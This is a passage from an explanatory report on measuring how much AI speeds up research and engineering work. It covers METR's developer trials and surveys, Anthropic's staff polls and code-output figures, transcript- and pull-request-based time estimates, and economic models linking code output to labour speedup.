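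*Formal Uplift* gives a similar example from one of its two authors, who began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one go. Work that would have taken months took minutes, but he thinks the gain in value was modest. He had done almost no personal software development before, which is evidence that the apps were worth little compared with the effort of building them without AI. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks help explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times more productive while economic growth remains modest.

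Still, a task that nobody did by hand can be valuable. If a program would take 1,000 hours to write and be worth 900 hours of other work, a sensible team doesn't write it. An AI that writes it in a day then gives the team nearly 900 hours of value, so the new-task speedup exaggerates the benefit only slightly. We can infer from the team's earlier choice only that the program was worth less than the time needed to write it by hand.

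The estimated productivity gain also depends on whether an evaluator measures how people spent their time before they had AI or afterwards. Suppose AI makes some tasks five times faster, these tasks take up 10% of working time, and the elasticity of substitution between them and other tasks is 2. By Cunningham's calculation, productivity rises by 40% if the 10% is the share before AI, but by only 8.7% if it is the share afterwards. In the second case, the tasks originally took up 2% of working time, and their share grew because AI made them faster.

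Someone who knows both shares can work out the elasticity, and from it the value uplift. If the engineer's coding goes four times faster and its share of her day rises from 50% to 80%, the elasticity is 2 and the value uplift is 2.5. This assumes that the elasticity stays the same as the task gets faster. Cunningham doubts this for very large changes, and gives the example of gold. If gold became cheap enough, people would use it in place of steel and bronze, but that would be hard to predict from what they buy at today's price.

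He suggests a more direct test: add a small burden to each task, such as five minutes of CAPTCHA puzzles, and see which tasks people drop. If someone drops a task to avoid the puzzles, it was worth little more to them than the time it already took, however long it would have taken without AI.

### Value uplift and faster staff

For a single worker, the time-based definition of value uplift is close to Greenblatt's test with faster staff. Neither *Formal Uplift* nor Greenblatt's post on Mythos makes this comparison; it is inferred from their definitions.

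With AI, the engineer in the first example produces work worth 8 in a day. Without AI, she could produce the same value in 16 hours by doing eight coding jobs and eight meetings, so her value uplift is 2. If she worked twice as fast at everything, she could fit those 16 hours into an eight-hour day and be as useful as she is with AI, so her serial labour speedup is also 2. Both measures let her choose different tasks when she has no AI, so Cadillac tasks don't inflate either one.

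Greenblatt's test uses the value of the new day as its target. It gives a speedup of 1.375 for the researcher who needs exactly four coding jobs. A worker without AI could always match her new day by repeating the same tasks. So for tasks done at her own pace, the serial labour speedup can't exceed the new-task speedup, even if value doesn't scale in proportion.

The new-task speedup corresponds to what Greenblatt, in his post for Redwood Research, calls "current work acceleration", which is how much slower a company would have been if it had done all of last week's work without AI. METR (2026), which surveyed technical workers about speed and value separately, guesses that Anthropic's staff may have had something like this in mind when they reported their productivity gains. If so, a reported fourfold gain could mean much less than a fourfold serial labour speedup. With an equal division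 of time and the square-root rule, a new-task speedup of 4 corresponds to a value uplift of about 2.6, and with Cadillac tasks the uplift could be lower.

Value uplift and serial labour speedup match less closely when work involves waiting, because extra hours give a researcher's training runs more time to finish and working faster does not. Suppose she would need 16 hours without AI to match what she now does in eight hours with it, and four of the 16 would be unavoidable waiting. Her value uplift is 2. To finish in eight hours without AI, she would have to do the other 12 hours of work in four, so her serial labour speedup is 3.

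Shared compute has a similar effect on a whole company. One employee who speeds up can run more experiments by taking a larger share of the chips, but employees can't all do this at once. Under the Cobb-Douglas rule with a labour exponent of one half, a serial labour speedup of 2 therefore gives a ratio of values of only 1.41. The two definitions of value uplift agreed for the engineer because twice the time gave her twice the value. They disagree here because doubling labour without adding chips gives less than twice the value.

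Coordination can make an individual's figure too high or too low. An engineer who produces four times as much code may leave her colleagues with four times as much to review, and their lost time doesn't appear in her value uplift. Her figure can also be too low, because she can't hold meetings at double speed with colleagues who work at the normal pace, whereas Greenblatt's test speeds up everyone together.

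An average across employees depends on how much weight each one gets. Price statisticians face the same choice, and they normally weight households in a national index by spending, which gives richer households more influence. Suppose AI doubles the productivity of 90 engineers and does nothing for ten senior researchers. The average value uplift is 1.9 if everyone counts equally, but 1.5 if employees are weighted by the value they produce and the ten researchers produce half of the company's total.

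Even a well-weighted average can miss part of AI's contribution. METR notes that the value uplift of individual researchers leaves out changes in how a company organises itself and research that AI does autonomously. If a company runs agents overnight on projects that belong to no one, no staff member would count the results as their own work, but Greenblatt's test would include them.

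## Measuring the speedup with trials and staff surveys

No company can try out staff who work four times faster, so evaluators have to estimate AI's contribution in other ways. They can time people on similar tasks with and without AI, which gives a reliable figure for those tasks if people cooperate. They can also survey workers about any measure of speedup, including Greenblatt's, but the workers may not know the answer.

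### METR's trials with open-source developers

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source software developers. The developers chose their own tasks and described each one before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Over many tasks, random assignment makes the tasks done with AI about as hard as those done without it, so a large difference in average time should be due to the AI.

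METR (2026) reports that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. The confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) was 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed that AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, so their estimate was off by about 40 percentage points.

METR began a similar trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers returned from the original group and 47 new ones joined, many of them from smaller and less mature projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks. The last column below converts the change in time into a speedup.

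| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with AI having no effect. The data for the returning developers are also compatible with a speedup of 1.6. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but mainly because of conversations with participants. It considers the new data only very weak evidence about the size of the increase.

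It is also unclear which measure of speedup the trials estimate. The developers picked their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so METR suspects that the mix was between what people choose without AI and what they choose with it. This probably mattered little in early 2025, because AI didn't seem to change what the developers worked on, so old-task speedup, new-task speedup and value uplift should have been similar. In the later trial, though, some developers said they were attempting different kinds of tasks that suited AI agents.

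### The missing developers and tasks

To join such a trial, developers must agree to do about half of their tasks without AI. In late 2025 more developers refused, even though METR paid them to work on tasks they chose. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, but METR thinks the main reason was that developers now expected more from AI. The trial therefore left out the people who thought AI helped them most.

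Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

A few such omissions can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take her two hours with AI. Without AI, eight would take 2.2 hours each and the other two would take 20 hours each. Over all ten tasks, AI makes her 2.9 times as fast. If she withholds the two 20-hour tasks, the trial shows a speedup of only 1.1.

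METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower limit on how much AI helps these developers. That is reasonable for the speed of their current work but less certain for its value, because the developer in the example might never have spent 20 hours on either of the long tasks. If those tasks were worth only a little more than the two hours they take with AI, leaving them out brings the result closer to her value uplift.

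Agents cause a different problem, because people do other things while an agent works. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task that would take her an hour by hand. The task still takes an hour, but she spends only ten minutes of it giving instructions and checking the work, and the other 50 on something unrelated. She could truthfully record either an hour, for a speedup of 1, or ten minutes, for a speedup of 6. Some participants told METR that this made it hard to report their time.

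Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the hardest tasks when working without AI, the remaining tasks take less time, which makes AI seem less useful than it is. Other developers said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, differed with and without AI, so the times were not always for equivalent work.

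*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent analysis of METR's published data, roughly estimates how much the missing data matter. It found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25% for the developer whom AI seemed to help most. If half of the data were missing and resembled these favourable cases, the overall speedup would be about 20%.

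TFD deliberately made choices that favoured a high figure, but stresses that no such adjustment can correct for data nobody collected. The true figure could still be higher than 20%. A task that takes two hours with AI and 20 hours without it is far outside what these estimates assume, and at least one developer was withholding such tasks.

METR is considering several new designs:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade people to follow the rules.
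- METR could give everyone the same tasks, which would prevent withholding, but the result would then depend on which tasks METR chose.
- It could also allow each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. People would then choose their work knowing which tools they had, so this design comes closest to testing value uplift, provided someone could judge the value of what they produced. But it would make it harder to recruit people who depend on AI, and METR would need more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

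All these designs have the drawback of requiring someone to work without AI. As AI improves, working without it takes longer relative to working with it, so METR expects that trials may become more expensive. Its trials also provide little direct evidence about AI companies, whose staff have earlier access to new models and do different work.

### METR's survey of technical workers

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The largest group, 129 people, were academics or PhD students. Another 87 were software engineers, 71 worked as researchers, and 48 were managers or had founded a company. It asked one question about speed and three about value, defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Each question corresponds roughly to one of the measures of speedup.

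| What METR asked respondents to estimate | Closest measure |
|---|---|
| How long their tasks would have taken without AI | New-task speedup |
| How many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's | Value uplift, measured in time |
| How many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them | Parallel labour speedup, for one person |
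| What fraction of the value they would have produced without AI | Value uplift, after inverting the fraction |

The median answer was 3x for speed, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected speed to come out higher because of Cadillac tasks, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. On such a task, an academic might spend a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. This would give a speedup of 3.9x even if AI didn't speed up the rest of the week's work.

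METR also asked respondents one of the value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. Respondents therefore thought their uplift had risen by about half in a year, and expected it to rise by only a quarter in the next.

The figure for 2025 matches what people believed at the time. Developers in METR's first trial perceived a gain of about 32%, though their measured speedup was 0.84, a slowdown. The match suggests that people remember their earlier impressions fairly well, but it isn't evidence that those impressions were right.

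### How well the answers agree

METR expected people to give a higher number for copies of themselves than for months of work, since several people can't divide a job perfectly. For example, if the parallelisation exponent is 0.5, someone who would need two months to match last month's work should ask for four copies of herself. The answers did not clearly show this pattern. Perhaps most people's work is easy to share among two or three colleagues, in which case the right number of copies would be closer to two. Or respondents may have had a general sense of how much AI helped and given roughly that number whatever the question.

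METR designed the question about the fraction of value so that someone who answered "two months" to the other question would answer "half", but the two sets of answers differed meaningfully. METR notes that respondents found different questions more intuitive, and that using each person's preferred question gives broadly similar results.

As another check on the figures, METR asked people how much of a month's salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for that month. The median answer was 29%. If workers received the full value of what they produced, and would lose 29% of it without AI, their value uplift would be 1/0.71, or about 1.4, which is within the range of the other answers.

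But most of that value usually goes to the employer, not the worker. Someone whose pay would be unaffected might give up very little salary for a tool that doubled her output, or quite a lot for one that only made her job more pleasant. METR also had to use an AI model to estimate salaries from employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their whole estimated wage. It considers the result weak evidence. In future it would like to ask employers what they would pay, and to take people's AI away for a month with some probability, so that their answers would have consequences.

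METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR suggests that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. They might have lowered them too far, or their work might suit AI less well. METR weakly favours the view that its staff's estimates were closer to the truth, but the survey has no measured speedup to compare them with.

The highest answers look doubtful. Seven respondents reported a value uplift of at least 10x on two or more questions. METR looked at the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their claims did not match its sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as an increase in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to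 judge the remaining two.

### Who answered

METR found its respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own professional networks. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People who finish a long survey about AI may have unusually strong views on it. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each, which may have attracted some people less interested in the subject.

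About half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and those who used AI more reported larger gains. Practice may make AI more useful, or people may use it more when it suits their work. Either way, the median depends on how many heavy users took part.

Many respondents also had trouble with the numbers. METR removed ten of the original 359 because their answers had several serious problems, but only about a third of respondents had no warning signs. By far the most common problem was an impossible division of working time, such as shares that added up to at least 150%. People who can't consistently divide up their own week will probably also struggle to estimate what they would have produced without AI.

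### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about their productivity gains from AI and reported the results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. For Claude Opus 4.5, 18 technical employees each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research and engineering tasks. Anthropic recruited them mainly from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. Their median estimate was a productivity improvement of 100% (2x), and the mean was 220% (3.2x).

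Anthropic had decided that the survey would count as evidence against a dangerous level of AI research ability if the median estimate stayed below 3x and fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely replace a junior researcher. The median easily met the first condition, but the mean would not have. Most participants would rather have lost Opus 4.5 than Claude Code, so much of the benefit apparently came from the software around the model.

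For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (2x) and a mean of 152% (about 2.5x), according to the system card passage quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026). The median was the same as for Opus 4.5, and the mean was lower, even though Opus 4.6 was newer. With fewer than 20 people in each survey, a few extreme answers can easily move the mean this much.

The claim about Mythos Preview came from a larger group. Anthropic surveyed technical staff on their productivity uplift "relative to zero AI assistance" and reported a geometric mean of about 4x. It said that it took this result seriously and that the figure matched the company's own experience of the model. It did not publish the survey question at that point.

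Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) describes the survey as an informal poll on the company's Slack, which 130 employees chose to answer. Anthropic asked them how much more they had produced in the past week than they would have without any AI models, and told them a quick guess was enough. They could choose 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x, or 20x and above. Anyone who had not used Mythos meaningfully was supposed to skip the question.

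The instructions told people to count only work on core team projects that they would have done with or without AI. This should exclude most Cadillac tasks, so the question comes closer to measuring old-task speedup than new-task speedup. Old-task speedup is normally no higher than value uplift, so the 4x figure is even more striking if the question is taken literally. But people may not have been able to follow the instruction when they were guessing quickly. Anthropic does not expect quick reactions to such a question to give reliable data, especially because staff often did different kinds of work when models were weaker. It is very uncertain about the number but considers the poll somewhat useful for tracking changes over time.

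Nobody could report that AI had slowed them down, because the lowest option was 1x. The geometric mean also doesn't show how much people's answers differ. It would be 3.9x if half of the staff chose 3x and half chose 5x, but also if half chose 1.5x and half chose 10x.

If every project needed equal amounts of work from both halves of the staff, one after the other, then by Amdahl's law projects would go 3.75 times faster in the company with answers of 3x and 5x, but only 2.6 times faster in the one with answers of 1.5x and 10x. Answers at Anthropic varied widely, so we can't tell from their average how much faster the company as a whole worked.

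In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and another four gave it at least an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. This is compatible with a large uplift, because a model can save a lot of time without doing a whole job. In the first weeks of use, staff credited Mythos with several major research contributions. Anthropic looked into these claims and found the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

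Anthropic did not run a separate survey for Opus 4.7, which was less capable than Mythos. In an earlier 2025 survey about AI use at work, it had asked employees to recall what share of their work involved AI a year before. The first item on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* was the employee's name. People who must give their name may hesitate to tell an AI company that its product does little for them, so anonymous answers or outside interviewers would be better.

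### Whether 4x is plausible

Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that Mythos gave Anthropic a serial labour speedup of 4. He estimated 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering alone, in a post for Redwood Research that he wrote before Anthropic had published the question. He believed that reasonably informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the speedup in some detail would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

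If he came to believe the higher figure, his median estimate for AI that can fully automate coding at an AI company would move from four years away to about 1.3, and his estimate for parity in AI research would move from five years to about 2.5. Most of this change would come from learning that AI was already more capable than he had thought, and much less from faster progress afterwards.

This gives readers who share his view of AI progress a reason to doubt the 4x figure, but it isn't independent evidence that the figure is wrong. His own 1.55 is also only a guess. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that coding models provided a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%, much lower than the figures from the company's surveys. He seems to have meant the overall effect on the company's progress, which should be smaller than the effect on labour.

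### How much to discount what people report

It is tempting to correct the surveys with the error from METR's first trial. But the developers' mistake can be described in two ways, and they lead to different corrections. They underestimated the time they needed with AI by 40 percentage points of the time they would have needed without it. They also thought they were about 1.5 times faster than they really were. Applied to larger claims, these corrections give:

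| Reported speedup | Corrected by 40 percentage points of time | Corrected by a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 2.7 |

The 1.54 in the bottom row nearly matches Greenblatt's estimate, but only by coincidence. Nobody knows whether errors grow with the size of the speedup, and the trial involved 16 developers using the tools of early 2025. People with a year of practice might judge agents more accurately, or less accurately because they now rarely do the same work by hand.

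Other research can't establish the size of the error either. METR notes that surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when AI was much better. To METR's knowledge, its first trial is still the only study to have collected both survey and experimental evidence from the same people on the same measure.

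### Better surveys

Greenblatt still considers surveys one of the best ways to assess the speedup, especially for models that outsiders can't use. Writing for Redwood Research, he asked Anthropic to publish the exact survey question and how long people spent answering it. The Opus 4.7 card later included some of this information. He also wants the company to publish its official estimate of the speedup and those of particular leaders, using a precise definition such as serial labour speedup. If the company doesn't think a survey means much, he would like it to say so. Ideally, a third party would interview staff and managers at several companies in the same way.

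He would choose respondents who understand the different kinds of uplift and are interested in forecasting AI, even if they are not typical employees. METR's results suggest that such people would give lower answers, since its own staff know the subject well and gave the lowest. METR instead recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity within the company, how much more value employees produce. These respondents see the results of many people's work and may be less attached to their own tools. But a manager may see an increase in code without knowing how much of it was needed.

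METR and Greenblatt agree that the choice of survey question matters more than it might seem, and METR advises companies to ask about value rather than speed. METR would also shorten its own survey, which many participants found tiring, and run it inside the major AI companies to compare their employees' answers with other people's. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. In March 2027, for example, respondents could report whether AI had raised the value of their work by the 2.5x they had forecast. These answers would still be self-reports, but people might forecast more carefully if they expect to be asked about their forecasts later.

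## Estimating the speedup from agent logs and code output

Coding agents leave a record of everything people ask them to do, and companies already keep every change to their code. An evaluator can study these records without asking people to work without AI, as a trial does, or relying on what they believe, as a survey does. But the records don't show how long the same work would have taken without AI, or whether anyone would have done it, so the evaluator has to estimate both.

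### METR's study of Claude Code transcripts

METR estimated time savings from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, it divided the estimated time the tasks would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on them with AI. Allowing for variation between days, this time-savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

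To estimate the time spent with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was working with several agents. The measure is rough because a single short message counts as ten minutes, while half an hour of reading an agent's code without typing may not count at all.

GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarising what the agent did, while keeping the changes to the code. GPT-5 then judged which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results without AI. METR told it to count no time for failed or abandoned work, fixes for trivial bugs the agent had introduced, or work that exists only because of agents, such as writing instructions for them.

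METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated times for another eight from the task descriptions and resulting code changes. On average, the judge came within a factor of two to three of these estimates, and the correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. METR thinks this is good enough to tell a factor of 1 from a factor of 10 or 100. But nobody did the 34 tasks by hand, so the staff and the judge could have made the same mistakes. METR didn't separately check whether the judge could tell success from failure.

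The last column of this table is calculated from METR's figures, assuming an eight-hour day in which AI helps only with work done in Claude Code.

| Staff member | Time-savings factor | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Average number of main agents running | Speedup over the whole day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.62 | 11.32 | 2.32 | not applicable |
| B | 6.34 | 4.05 | 1.52 | 3.7 |
| C | 5.08 | 3.87 | 1.40 | 3.0 |
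| D | 3.90 | 1.98 | 1.17 | 1.7 |
| E | 3.33 | 2.99 | 1.19 | 1.9 |
| F | 3.15 | 3.19 | 1.26 | 1.9 |
| G | 2.11 | 1.26 | 1.05 | 1.2 |

By the judge's estimates, staff member A completed the equivalent of roughly 130 hours of engineering on an average active day, and more than a year and a half of full-time work in one month. He often has more than ten terminal sessions open. He writes detailed plans and checking instructions in advance, so agents can sometimes run alone for one to three hours or more while he starts others.

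People who ran more agents at once tended to have higher factors. METR can't tell whether running more agents caused this, and the extra tasks may have been worth less. But developers in METR's trials completed one task at a time, so the trials may have missed some of the benefit of running several agents.

### Why the factors are a soft upper bound

METR considers each person's time-savings factor a soft upper bound on their uplift, mainly because AI changes which tasks people do. One staff member judged that they wouldn't have made 3.5 of eight code changes without AI. That work made up about 47% of the estimated manual time. If it had no value, a factor of 4 would fall to about 2.1.

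In the most extreme session, staff member A sent only two messages, asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. The judge estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes (about 13 hours) by hand, which gives a speedup factor of 196. Staff member A probably would not have spent that long comparing the tools himself.

The judge also seems to overestimate manual time, since it gave longer times than people did in most of the 34 test cases. Its estimates assume a generic experienced engineer, but staff usually work in their own specialities, where they are faster. It also processes each transcript separately, so its estimates don't account for someone undoing the work in a later session or starting again after a failure. METR asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made their work that day. All their answers were below the judge's figure, and most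 were below its 90% confidence interval.

Most staff also spend only part of the day with Claude Code. Staff member D's work with it went 3.9 times faster, but this implies a speedup of only 1.7 times for the whole day. The 1.7 figure is a new-task speedup, so it can be higher than D's value uplift.

The bound is soft because staff also use AI outside Claude Code. If a chatbot sped up someone's writing more than Claude Code sped up their programming, their overall uplift could exceed the factor from the transcripts. METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

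### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

METR took its definition of the time-savings factor from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which covers 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai. Claude read each conversation and estimated how long a competent professional would have needed and how long the user had spent. By its estimates, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI reduced the time by about 80%, a speedup of about 5 times.

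Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects that had recorded how long each task took. Claude saw only a title and a description of each task. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the estimates and the recorded times was 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.67 for the developers, who knew the code. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

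This test covered only the time without AI. Claude's estimate of how long users spent with AI was also rough, because it had no record of what they did after the conversation. A user might spend an hour checking and rewriting an answer that took two minutes to get. Anthropic acknowledges that including this work would reduce the estimated time savings.

Anthropic then extended the result to the whole US economy. It matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a database of the tasks in each occupation, and assumed that the time savings in the conversations applied to every instance of those tasks. It calculated that if everyone adopted current AI over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year.

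In METR's summary of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages, and it makes these tasks five times faster, so productivity rises by about 0.11 × ln(5), or roughly 17%. METR thinks this is probably an overestimate of the true uplift, because each O*NET task is a group of different tasks and people can change what they do within the group. One might otherwise expect it to be a lower limit, because the 11% reflects the tasks people did before AI.

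Suppose an office worker spends two hours a week on memos, both before and after she starts using AI. She used to write only memos about confidential negotiations, which AI can't help with. Now she spends an hour on those and an hour on memos summarizing public reports, which she writes five times faster with AI. Under Anthropic's method, memos would still take two hours a week and AI would appear to make them five times faster. But AI hasn't sped up the kind of memo she used to write, and the summaries may be worth very little.

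With enough substitution of this kind, even an enormous speedup on the observed tasks could add almost no value. METR adds that a 2026 follow-up by Anthropic tries other elasticities but still treats each O*NET task as uniform. An AI company that sorts staff work into categories such as "debugging" would have the same problem if staff started fixing different bugs.

### Pull requests to OpenAI's Codex

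Epoch AI adapted METR's method to public code, studying 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each merged change without AI, and Epoch used the median of their estimates. It then added up the estimated hours for each contributor on each day.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with at least 12 hours of estimated work | Days with at least 24 hours |
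|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day, so if the estimates are right, the last column should show help from AI. The increase is clearer since late 2025 than since the first quarter in the table, when only two days exceeded 24 hours.

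Epoch's method of assigning hours may explain some of these days. It divides the estimated hours for a change evenly among the days on which the contributor saved a version of the code. If an engineer works on a change for three days but saves it only on the last, all three days of work are counted on that day. This could happen in any quarter, so it affects the level more than the trend, unless people's saving habits changed.

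The AI judges' estimates of the amount of work also varied. For the typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch can't rely on METR's check of its own judge either, because METR gave its judge transcripts of whole sessions, whereas Epoch gave its models only the code and its descriptions.

Merged code has an advantage over transcripts because somebody accepted it into the project. METR's judge often had to assume a task had succeeded because the user moved on without complaining. But Epoch doesn't know how many hours the contributors worked, so it can't calculate a speedup. Its records also begin in April 2025, when coding agents were already available. Epoch describes the results as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

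### From eight times the code to a labour speedup

A company that has kept its code since before AI could write much of it can compare output over a longer period. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, which it gives as 2021 to 2025 in one place and 2024 in another. The amount per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024, so any of those years gives about the same baseline, but including 2025 would raise it. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is almost certainly larger than the true productivity gain.

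In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out the serial labour speedup that this increase implies. He began with a Cobb-Douglas rule in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else she produces:

Y = (code)^s × (other work)^(1−s)

Here s is the share of her time she spent coding before AI. Under this rule, it is best for her to keep the same division of time however fast coding becomes. If AI doesn't help with her other work, she produces as much of that as before. Her speedup U then depends only on s and on M, the factor by which her code output has risen:

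U = M^s

Kwa sets s at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked considered reasonable. The speedup is then 8^0.5, or 2.83.

He sets s, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, at one half for simplicity and says that a fuller analysis should vary it. The same increase in code gives a speedup of 1.87 if the share is 30%, 2 if it is one third, and 4.29 if it is 70%.

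### Why the elasticity hardly matters here

Cobb-Douglas assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. To try other values, Kwa uses the CES formula that gave the value uplift for the engineer who divided her day between coding and meetings. With g for how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding, it is:

U = ((1−s) + s g^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

Outsiders don't know g, but they can infer it from the increase in code. Code output rises by g multiplied by the change in the time people spend coding. If they divide their time in the best way, this gives:

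M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With s at one half and M at 8, the two equations determine both g and U for each elasticity. Kwa's results include:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Serial labour speedup (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

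At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers need other work to go with their code, so they use AI mainly to free up time for that work. They now spend only 17% of their time coding, and each hour of coding must be 23 times as productive to yield eight times the code. At an elasticity of 2, code can replace much of their other work, so they spend most of their day coding, and each hour needs to be only 4.8 times as productive to yield the same amount.

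A low elasticity therefore implies a large increase in coding speed that is worth relatively little, and a high elasticity implies a smaller increase that is worth more. For elasticities near 1, Kwa gives the combined effect as:

Change in ln U ≈ s(1−s) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ−1)

The first term in the square brackets reflects the greater value of fast coding when substitution is easy. The second reflects the lower coding speed needed to explain the same amount of code. They cancel when ln M is 2, or when code output grows by a factor of e² (about 7.39). For an eightfold increase, the bracket is 0.08, so raising σ by 1 changes the speedup by about 2%.

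This near-perfect cancellation is a coincidence. If code output rose twentyfold, the same equations would give speedups of 3.4, 4.5 and 6.0 at elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2. Kwa still thinks the increase in code is always a better guide than coding speed, because it also reflects how people choose to spend their time. For the engineer whose coding went four times faster, the value uplift could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.

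An eightfold increase in code output also rules out perfect complements, at least within the model. If each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, code output can't grow faster than the other work. A researcher who spent half her time coding could at most double her other work, even if coding took no time, so her code could at most double too.

Kwa also considers elasticities below 0.5 implausible, since they would require coding to be more than 23 times faster and to take up less than 17% of staff time. But this assumes that staff write only code that is worth their time. Someone confident that research needs code and thinking in fairly fixed proportions could instead conclude that much of the new code isn't useful.

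### High-stakes and low-stakes code

The model so far treats all code alike. AI probably speeds up work on a throwaway script much more than work on code for a large training run, where a mistake is expensive. Kwa therefore divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes code, and assumes that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. For example, if AI made work on low-stakes code 27 times faster, it would make work on high-stakes code 3 times faster.

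He gives the two kinds of code an elasticity of 0.5, because a pile of scripts can't easily replace one carefully written piece of infrastructure. Coding as a whole still takes half of the researcher's time. An eightfold increase in total code then implies:

| Share of coding time on low-stakes code before AI | Speed of low-stakes coding | Speed of high-stakes coding | Serial labour speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
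| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

The speedup is lower than 2.83 because counting lines gives both kinds of code equal weight. In the 50% row, staff write about 12 times as much low-stakes code as before but only about 4 times as much high-stakes code. In total they write eight times as much code, but it is worth only about six times as much. The results are also somewhat more sensitive to the elasticity than before. When low-stakes code takes up 90% of coding time, changing the elasticity between the two kinds moves the speedup by up to 11%.

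### Other explanations for the increase in code

AI might use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their changes added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83. If that ratio also applies at Anthropic, the eightfold increase in lines corresponds to about a 4.4-fold increase in work done, and the model with two kinds of code gives a speedup of 1.84 to 2.08.

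Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, and newer models don't seem much wordier than older ones, so most of the later increase should have another cause. But he allows that verbosity could grow if researchers no longer have time to read the code.

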